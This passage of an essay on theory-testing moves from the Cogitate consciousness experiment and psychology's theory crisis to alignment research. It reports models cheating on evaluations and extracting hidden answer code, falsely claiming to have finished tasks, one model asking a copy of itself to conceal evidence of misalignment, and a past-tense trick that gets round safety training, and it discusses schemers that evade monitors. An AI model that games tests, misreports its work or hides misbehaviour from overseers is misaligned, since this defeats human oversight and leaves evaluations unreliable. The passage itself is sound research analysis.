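The consortium declined to name a winner. A test that both theories fail gives little reason to choose between them, although it may help a third. Recurrent processing theory, for example, also locates conscious vision at the back of the cortex, and the synchronisation that failed to appear is a more distinctive prediction of IIT. But the consortium hadn't registered what would count against recurrent processing theory, so supporters of that theory can't claim that it passed the same test.

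### The replies, and the charge of pseudoscience

Supporters of both theories can defend them against these results. GNWT's supporters can say that nobody asked the participants to notice when a picture disappeared, so they may not have been conscious of it. Ferrante and colleagues think the change to a blank screen was obvious enough that the workspace should have registered it in some way. GNWT's proponents have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. IIT's supporters can point to the 12 electrodes. The consortium accepts this as a possible explanation but says the study was the best test of IIT's prediction so far. It urges IIT's proponents to work out what the failure means for their theory.

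Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge a more general defence open to supporters of either theory, who could change the brain areas it predicts and keep its core idea. Nobody can yet test directly whether consciousness is integrated information or global broadcasting, so the Cogitate experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs. In Lakatos's terms, these claims belong to the protective belts of the two programmes.

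In September 2023, after press coverage of Cogitate's preliminary results, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. In the letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), they objected that on some interpretations of IIT even plants may be conscious. They said the label should apply until the whole theory was testable, because the parts researchers had tested were shared by many other theories or already known to be true.

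The letter was right that Cogitate did not test IIT's core, but the experiment did not test GNWT's core either, so this argument can't show that IIT is less scientific than its rival. A surprising consequence about plants doesn't make a theory unscientific either. The stronger complaint is that nobody knows how to check such a consequence, but the same is true of any theory of consciousness applied to a system that can't report its experience. Some signatories also weren't neutral, including Bernard Baars, who originated global workspace theory, and Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, who defend a higher-order theory.

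An essay in the online magazine IAI, *No theory of consciousness is scientific*, called the signatories irresponsible and noted that the letter had about ten times as many signatures as citations. The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented the critics' case at greater length. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the accusation exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which holds that consciousness is a matter of the computations a brain performs. In IIT, one starts from experience itself and works out what a physical system must be like to have it. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the charge critically and tried to draw constructive lessons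 from the dispute.

In their reply, Tononi and colleagues recast the dispute as one between frameworks. If they are right, better measurements of the prefrontal cortex won't end it.

Proponents of both theories have still kept working together. In February, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for tests in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi for IIT and Lionel Naccache for GNWT. Experimenters can record single neurons much more widely in animals than in patients, which should help with the sparse sampling, but a mouse can't describe what it saw. Cogitate has also begun to release its human recordings, including the set described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so supporters of other theories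 can register their own predictions and test them on existing data.

### Psychology's argument about weak theories

Psychologists have long worried that tests of their theories are too easy to pass. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Paul Meehl pointed out that better data make these tests harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist typically predicts a number, so a more precise instrument makes a wrong theory more likely to fail. A psychologist often predicts only that one group will score higher than another, or that two traits will go together. Since almost everything about people is slightly related to everything else, a large enough study will find some relation, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

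Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the theory being tested. The standard error of a correlation this small is about 1/√n for a sample of n people. With 100 people it is 0.1, so the correlation is only half a standard error from zero. With 10,000 people it is 0.01, and the correlation is five standard errors from zero. A theory that predicted only "a positive relation" would then seem strongly confirmed. Meehl later reported that in a survey of 57,000 Minnesota school pupils, all 105 pairings of 15 variables, such as birth order and religious preference, showed statistically significant associations.

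In *Addressing the Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2019), Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky located the weakness in the step from theory to hypothesis. Psychologists often test a hypothesis that their theory suggests but doesn't imply. If the result is negative, they can keep the theory, and if it is positive, the theory gains little. Bayes' rule shows how little:

odds on the theory afterwards = odds before × (probability of the result if the theory is true / probability if it is false)

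If a theory makes a positive result 60% likely, and it would otherwise be 50% likely, a positive result multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a negative one by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the theory makes the result 95% likely, and it would otherwise be 20% likely, a positive result multiplies the odds by 4.75 and a negative one by 0.06. It would take about nine independent positive results of the first kind to match one of the second. Registering the first prediction in advance, or replicating the experiment, would make the result more trustworthy without making it more informative about the theory. Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend stating theories as formal models, so that anyone can work out what they imply.

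Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann doubted that formal models would be enough. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2021), they gave three reasons why good psychological theories are so hard to develop, despite all the data available. There are too few robust phenomena for a theory to explain, it is often unclear whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure, and causes are hard to isolate. If a therapist gets a patient to worry less, for instance, the patient's sleep and mood will probably change too, so any of the three changes could explain an improvement in concentration. Theorists who formalise "worry" before anyone can measure it will get exact predictions about something ill-defined. Eronen and Bringmann therefore want psychologists to spend more time clarifying concepts and establishing phenomena.

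Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, argue that social scientists run one experiment at a time and assume that the published results will combine. Often even sound results can't be combined, because the theories are too imprecise to specify how two experiments differ in the respects that matter. If one study finds that groups outperform individuals and another finds the reverse, the difference could be due to the task, the size of the groups or the people in them. They propose mapping the possible experiments along such dimensions first, then sampling many of them. This makes the results comparable by design, but researchers still have to choose the dimensions.

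Cogitate avoided vague predictions better than most studies in psychology. It tested a prediction that a burst of activity would occur 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture disappeared, and the prediction failed. Almost any result would have been compatible with the vaguer claim that the prefrontal cortex is involved in consciousness.

### What these designs require, and where they don't work

Consciousness researchers had plenty of data before the Cogitate collaboration, but they lacked observations that one theory predicts and another rules out, so the data underdetermined the choice between theories. If two theories make a result equally likely, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and observing that result 400 times won't change the odds between them.

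An experiment can distinguish between rival theories only if they are precise enough to disagree about something measurable. But looking for such disagreements can lead researchers away from the theories' central claims, which may be the hardest to test fairly against each other. For example, the most testable disagreement between global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT) is about which brain areas are involved in consciousness. The ideas that give the theories their names, a global workspace and integrated information, remain untested.

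Researchers also need a way to add up mixed results. Cogitate had registered how central each prediction was, but had no formula for combining a successful prediction about duration with a failed one about synchronisation. Ferrante and colleagues say such a formula is urgently needed. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, sketches a Bayesian method. Without some agreed method, a good experiment may change few minds. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, examined several of the field's most widely debated findings and concluded that none had advanced the debates much.

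Such collaborations are also slow and expensive. Cogitate took about seven years to report its first experiment, which compared two of 29 theories. Those theories form 406 possible pairs, so the method can't cover the field one pair at a time. The method makes most sense for theories that already have many followers, which puts newer ones at a disadvantage. It also depends on theorists who are willing to state publicly which results would show they were wrong.

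Some fields, such as string theory and the study of past wars, can't use the full design. Alignment researchers who theorise about AI systems that don't exist yet have a similar problem. Parts of the method still work without a laboratory. Realists and their critics could agree on which alliances count as balancing and what frequency of balancing would be evidence against each side, and then have historians from neither camp code the alliances of a century that none of them has studied.

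## What alignment researchers can observe and compare

Alignment researchers mostly want to know how AI systems more capable than today's will behave when people rely on them and mistakes do serious harm. Nobody has built these systems yet, and putting one in charge of a power grid to see how it behaves would be too dangerous. Researchers can observe present models in ordinary use, run tests on them, and study simplified settings, such as small models deliberately trained to misbehave. All of these are proxies, measurable things that stand in for a property researchers can't observe directly.

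Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the claims alignment researchers want to support are also mostly negative. A single success is enough to show that a model can write a program, but however many good programs it writes, it might still sabotage a later one. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000 under those conditions. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. The estimate also applies to real use only if the tests resemble it, and they don't if the model can tell the two apart.

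### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute discuss a popular plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to make the next one safe. At each step, the research should produce an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research don't sabotage it. Much of their argument applies to human researchers too.

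Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say how they know. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

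Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many such tasks because it relies on proxies. Someone who wants a model to score higher on a coding benchmark can change the training, run the benchmark and try again. Researchers can do the same with an honesty test, but if they want the model to be honest, they then have to judge from the score whether a more capable model would be honest in a situation the test doesn't cover. Even proofs have a fuzzy part, since a person has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning.

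Scientists have often misjudged theoretical progress and corrected themselves later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The delay did little harm because nobody's safety depended on the theory. An alignment researcher who is too optimistic may discover the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. This is why Bowkis and colleagues think that ordinary trial and error could correct such mistakes too late.

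The argument depends on whether small failures reliably come before large ones, because researchers could then learn from the small ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They expect this to become harder as models improve, but they don't estimate when. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that trial and error will always be enough, but it isn't evidence that trial and error has already stopped working.

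They also expect automation to make mistakes harder to find. If reviewers catch ninety of the hundred errors in an agent's reports, training the agent to win approval will tend to remove the kinds of error they catch and leave the other ten. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

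### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Even if every paper is sound, people can misjudge the combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example doesn't include numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Each paper reports that it passed a test which a model that isn't scheming always passes. If the shared assumption is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes all of them. There is a 10% chance that it is wrong, so the probability that a scheming model passes any one test is

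0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Someone who treats the ten papers as independent will put the probability that a scheming model passes all ten tests at 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The correct figure is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.101

which is about forty times as high, because the scheming model passes everything whenever the assumption is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the model is scheming:

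| Papers, all reporting a pass | Treated as independent | Allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 0.063% | 2.46% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.44% |

After ten papers, a careless reader believes the risk is about 1 in 1,600 when it is about 1 in 41. None of the papers contains an error, and each reports its own uncertainty correctly.

Ten more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One paper with an equally good test that doesn't rely on the assumption would reduce it from 2.46% to 1.37%. Proof that the assumption is right would reduce it to 0.024%. Theorists can therefore contribute a lot without producing new data, by identifying the assumptions a body of experiments relies on.

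In practice, nobody has a complete list of these assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents may share training data, reviewers may share biases, and whole fields may share methods. A group of papers can also be connected even if no two of them appear to be. Safety engineers have proposed drawing networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but they can only include the connections they know about. Relying on a few key papers instead would make the evidence easier to add up, but the result would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

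### Models and measures that keep changing

Results in AI are also hard to accumulate because the models change quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A researcher who spends six months studying the leading model may publish after three or four others have led. The findings can still be right, but someone has to check whether they hold for the new models.

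Most of this turnover presumably reflects real improvement, but some changes of leader are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. The table that accompanies Epoch AI's finding about GPT-4 reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 (uncertainty range 158.43 to 170.30) and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22). The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the data don't show which model is better.

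The index also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly added benchmarks would count toward it. New benchmarks can change a ranking even if the models stay the same. Suppose model A scores 80 and 60 on two benchmarks and model B scores 65 and 70. A has the higher average, 70 to 67.5. If A then scores 50 on a third benchmark and B scores 65, B has the higher average, 66.7 to 63.3.

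Sometimes one experiment on one model produces several results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

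| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as robust. Under the usual rule, according to Transformer, the model is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Repeating the same test wouldn't help much, because the three rules measure different things.

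METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but this method could miss a model that broke with the trend.

### What plentiful observations can test

Alignment researchers are arguably no longer short of observations. They can run the same model thousands of times, read its reasoning, and retrain it with one change. People who study war can't do anything similar. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

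Researchers can also investigate real incidents. OpenAI monitored its internal use of its models and shared the incidents it found with METR. In some of them, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

One such incident refutes the claim that present models never try to hide misbehaviour, but it can't show how often they will. Any account of the motive would be an after-the-fact interpretation of the kind Merton described, though it can still suggest an experiment. For example, if the model hid the evidence because it expected the evidence to count against it, it should conceal less when told that mistakes carry no penalty.

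Researchers can also test claims about causes. For example, many expect a model to hide its intentions if its developer penalises it for stating them, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models this way. Researchers can test this by training two copies of a model, penalising only one, and comparing them. Current models are enough to show whether the effect exists and how it changes with model size.

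Alignment researchers can also test methods for fixing known problems. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This is evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment work. But somebody had already identified those failures, so the study provides little evidence about the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which nobody knows there is a failure to fix.

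Tests on present models can't settle claims about what a system will do once it understands its overseers better than they understand it. One theory might predict that such a system will behave well until it has a real chance to take control, while a rival theory might predict that it will always behave well. Both predict good behaviour in every test that researchers can safely run, so no number of passed tests would change the odds between them.

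The same difficulty already affects how people interpret incidents. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that much less misbehaviour in future models could be concerning, since the models might have learned to evade detection. It found this especially plausible because OpenAI had reported attempts at concealment.

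Vasquez would probably ask what result could count as good news on this view. METR's position is consistent, because seeing misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, while seeing none fits both a safe model and failed monitoring. Telling these apart requires a separate measurement of the monitoring. A team could secretly train a model to misbehave and record how often the monitors notice. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research papers, in which one team hides errors and another looks for them. These exercises would measure how well people detect deception devised by other people, but a more capable model might deceive in different ways.

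### Four proposed remedies

Several authors have proposed ways to make results in AI more reliable and easier to compare. Applying these to the GPT-5.6 Sol figures shows how the proposals differ.

| Proposal | Question about the time horizon | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement theory for AI (2025) | What kind of quantity is it? | No, only outlined |
| Norms for alignment research (July 2026) | Can outsiders check it? | Scoring of 18 papers in two small exercises |
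| Benchmark criteria derived from theory (May 2026) | Does a pass separate solving a task from cheating? | One audit on paper |
| The study of training dynamics (June 2026) | Why did training produce a model that cheats? | Yes for training error, partly for memorisation, hardly for safety |

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the principle that numbers measure something only if relations between the numbers match relations between the things. If model A beats model B on some tasks but loses on others, there may be no single scale of capability on which to place them. The type of scale also determines which comparisons are valid. A ranking shows which model is better but not by how much. Hours have a true zero, so a 22-hour task is twice as long as an 11-hour one, but it doesn't follow that a model with a 22-hour horizon is twice as capable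 as one with an 11-hour horizon.

This would prevent some bad comparisons, but it wouldn't show that a test measures the right thing. A score could have perfect mathematical properties and still reflect how well a model recognises tests. Eronen and Bringmann's warning about formalising "worry" too early also applies to "honesty".

Navaie proposes eight principles, which include registering analyses in advance, publishing negative results and having outsiders try to break important claims. The requirements grow with the stakes. An exploratory paper mainly has to label its conjectures and uncertainties, but a claim used to justify deployment has to meet all eight.

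In Navaie's pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second coder scored three of them and gave the same score 83% of the time. Navaie concludes that independent verification was near zero in every group, but its average scores in the four groups were 0, 0.75, 1 and 1. Only full reporting and accounting for uncertainty scored zero in every group.

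These exercises show that people can apply the scoring. Navaie calls the code a proposal, "not a validated intervention", because nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better. Independent checks would probably help, but teams that replicate one another's work can all be wrong if they share a false assumption.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, wants researchers to derive a benchmark from a theory of the ability they claim to measure. They should state the claim, identify its theoretical assumptions, work out what the ability requires of a system, and check that a system without it would fail. Kalaitzidis applies this method to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously. One of their tests compares how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well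 because of its earlier training, without learning from feedback. A better test would cut off the feedback and see whether the learning changes.

The procedure suits alignment well. A test of honesty should separate an honest model from one that is honest only when it suspects a test, so researchers would have to vary the clues that give a test away. The problem is practical, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. But models may pick up clues that researchers don't know about. Kalaitzidis offers only candidate criteria, which still need testing on real systems.

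*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) argues that researchers spend too much time patching finished models and too little asking how training produced their behaviour. Patches can be brittle. For example, people have got around safety training by putting a forbidden question in the past tense. The paper would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, then change it during training, and finally design training to produce the property they want.

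Companies already predict a large model's final error on its training task from smaller runs, but nobody can yet reliably predict which particular passages it will memorise, and predicting safety properties remains an open problem. Researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later ones with better methods supported the prediction. Prout's followers also blamed their methods when the measurements went against them, and some of them were right. Biderman and colleagues report that the memorisation result holds across models, which makes it more convincing than a single result in the prediction's favour would be.

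This approach would make the rapid succession of models an advantage, because each new model would be a fresh test. Before a model finished training, researchers could register predictions about it, such as how often the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol will cheat. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fitted to past models might predict this without explaining anything, and such a curve could fail when a model starts to behave in a new way. Even a theory that passed the test would have predicted only the cheating that evaluators could detect.

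## Two lines of alignment theory judged by these criteria

Researchers can use the next model a company trains to test a theory of how training shapes models. Much of alignment theory has no such test, because it concerns what a weak judge could verify in principle or how an ideal agent would reason. This theory still divides into the same four kinds of work as theory in sociology.

Commentary is common, partly because many of the field's ideas first appeared in long blog posts. In 2020 Chi Nguyen published a detailed account of Paul Christiano's plan for "iterated amplification", in which an AI learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that AI. Christiano could show that Nguyen had misread the plan, but an experiment on a model could not, because the account is about what Christiano meant.

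*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is a framework. It recommends studying agents as parts of the world they act on, and no observation could refute that recommendation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton offered a unit theory in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It predicts what happens when someone generates many answers and keeps the one that an imperfect automatic score ranks highest:

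gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, for example, quality would peak at d = 5 and return to its starting level at d = 10. Measurements on a new model could contradict the formula. Other unit theories are theorems. For example, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open.

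Research programmes are rarer. The clearest example is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of the goals, beliefs and decisions of an agent that is part of its world, is harder to classify.

### Shimi's proposal for two paradigms

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi complained that readers classify new alignment research by its author or school. A complexity theorist can classify a paper by the type of result it contains, such as an algorithm or a lower bound. Shimi summarised alignment as "make AIs well-behaved" and proposed one paradigm for "AIs" and another for "well-behaved". The first would describe the AI systems people will build and would resemble a paradigm in natural science. The second would define good behaviour and would look more like theoretical computer science. Anyone who proposes a solution makes assumptions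 about both the systems and good behaviour, so Shimi wanted authors to state those assumptions.

Shimi gave two reasons against a single paradigm. If everyone worked on one abstraction, such as agency, understanding it could take decades, and powerful AI might arrive before then. If everyone fixed the meaning of both terms now, they might make excellent progress on the wrong problem. One reader replied that this was itself an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and Shimi agreed.

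The proposal is a framework, so its value depends on whether it helps anyone. It helps explain why the two lines' results are hard to compare. Debate researchers assume that AIs are models trained by competing with each other, and that a good answer is one a person would endorse after careful checking. Most work in agent foundations is about what good reasoning is, and leaves open how anyone will build the AI.

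### Debate: the original theorem and its first failure

Debate addresses the problem of training an AI on questions whose answers people can't check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. They proved that if both agents play optimally, debate lets an idealised judge, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The same judge can answer questions in P by itself, and questions in NP if one agent proposes solutions for it to check.

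For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. Say she claims 15 primes up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to divide that total too. After at most seven such steps, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add and to check whether that number is prime.

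Complexity theorists had studied contests between all-powerful arguers since 1981, so the mathematics was mostly old. The paper applied these ideas to the supervision of AI, which makes it a case of proliferation in Wagner and Berger's terms. It also relied on two strong assumptions. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the proposal as a whole assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said was an empirical question in any particular setting.

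Experiments with people followed. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts themselves. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by introducing cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. This elaboration also added scope, extending the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

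In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a failure they could not fix. In debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. If one step in 200 is wrong and nobody knows which, checking 20 steps finds the error only 10% of the time. An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because the opposing debater can always say it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

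This "obfuscated arguments problem" has a simple mathematical example. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can divide the possible factors into four ranges and claim that none of them contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of the four claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which.

The finding was a counterexample rather than a new theory, so it doesn't fit any of the five relations. Like the picture frame in the history of Euler's formula, it showed which assumption the result depended on. A Bob with unlimited computing power could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought that if the debaters were limited, the judge could trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a written proof that a fast checker can verify with the help of random numbers. Irving and others had already warned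 that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The experiments also showed that people can frequently produce such cases in ordinary language.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for an all-powerful honest debater. In their protocols, the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The judge consults a person a constant number of times, however long the task. They also allowed for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions, and checked the main theorem for this case in Lean.

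In return, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time. In the paper's example, an AI drafts a legal contract, and a person judges a small number of sentences that doesn't grow with the contract's length. The result elaborates on the 2018 theorem by making the debaters more realistic, but it covers fewer problems, a trade similar to the one chemists accepted when they gave up phlogiston.

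Writing everything out also means that debaters no longer explore only the disputed part of an argument, which was the main attraction of the first protocol. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to recover this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

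In the example with four ranges, Bob no longer has to find the error, because he can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 75%. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. If she picks one at random and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so on average she gains nothing.

The main theorem shows that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can stop her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers. It also shows that an honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

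Suppose that 200 of 300 studies find a drug effective. For the claim that most of the studies find it effective, ρ is 4, so a 0.1% doubt about each study creates at most a 0.4% doubt about the conclusion. If the conclusion instead required all 300 studies to be sound, ρ would be 300 and the doubt could reach 30%. The protocol rejects correct arguments this fragile because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

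One critic replied that this leaves open the original problem, which was how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The theorem's bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. But the protocol promises a saving over writing everything out only when ρ is much smaller than q, which favours arguments with many subclaims.

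The 2025 protocol comes closest to integration, because it combines the recursion of 2018 with the limited debaters of 2023. It doesn't keep everything from the 2023 rules, which let an honest debater win with a fragile argument. The first version of its main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. The version of July 23, 2026 defines stability by the probability that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong. This correction is a small elaboration in rigour, like the repair of Arrow's theorem after Blau's counterexample.

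### Fewer questions for the judge, or only one debater

Two papers from 2026 went in different directions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every gate in a logic circuit that computes the answer, and Bob points to one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

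This is an elaboration that adds precision, and it reuses the cross-examination idea from 2020. It also links debate to an old problem about circuit size. If someone proved that debates about a particular problem in NP require the judge to read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, where n is the length of the input, then that problem would need circuits with at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for such problems is about 5n.

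But the debaters in this paper again have unlimited computing power. A judge who reads 23 bits can trust the result only if Bob can find the faulty gate, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) offered a competing approach in *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubted that two equally able models, one of them truthful, would always be available, so they constructed protocols in which a judge questions a single untrusted model. Complexity theorists already had powerful results about single provers, but some of the most important don't relativise, meaning they can fail when an oracle is added. In alignment, the oracle represents human judgement, whose workings no program can inspect, so results that fail with an oracle are of little use.

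Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the conclusion is whether a person would answer "yes" to an odd number of 1,000 questions. One wrong answer reverses it, so the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong. If the result can change only when more than 1% are wrong, 300 random checks will expose a false result about 95% of the time. Their protocols need further steps because the model might also lie about which questions the computation asked. A second type of protocol drops the robustness requirement but needs the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, which suits a database better than a person.

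Robustness and stability are similar conditions. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that a judge could trust a large argument if only many flaws could make it wrong. Two rival approaches have since arrived at precise versions of that condition, which looks like cumulative progress. Both therefore depend on whether important real-life arguments have this property. Chen and colleagues suggest making human answers robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random slips, but not with a misconception they all share.

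### What experiments on debate have tested

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns revealing them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could mislead it by choosing which pixels to show, but they couldn't lie about a pixel's value.

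Later tests mostly used reading comprehension, where the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one or two rounds of arguments did not help people answer hard questions. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

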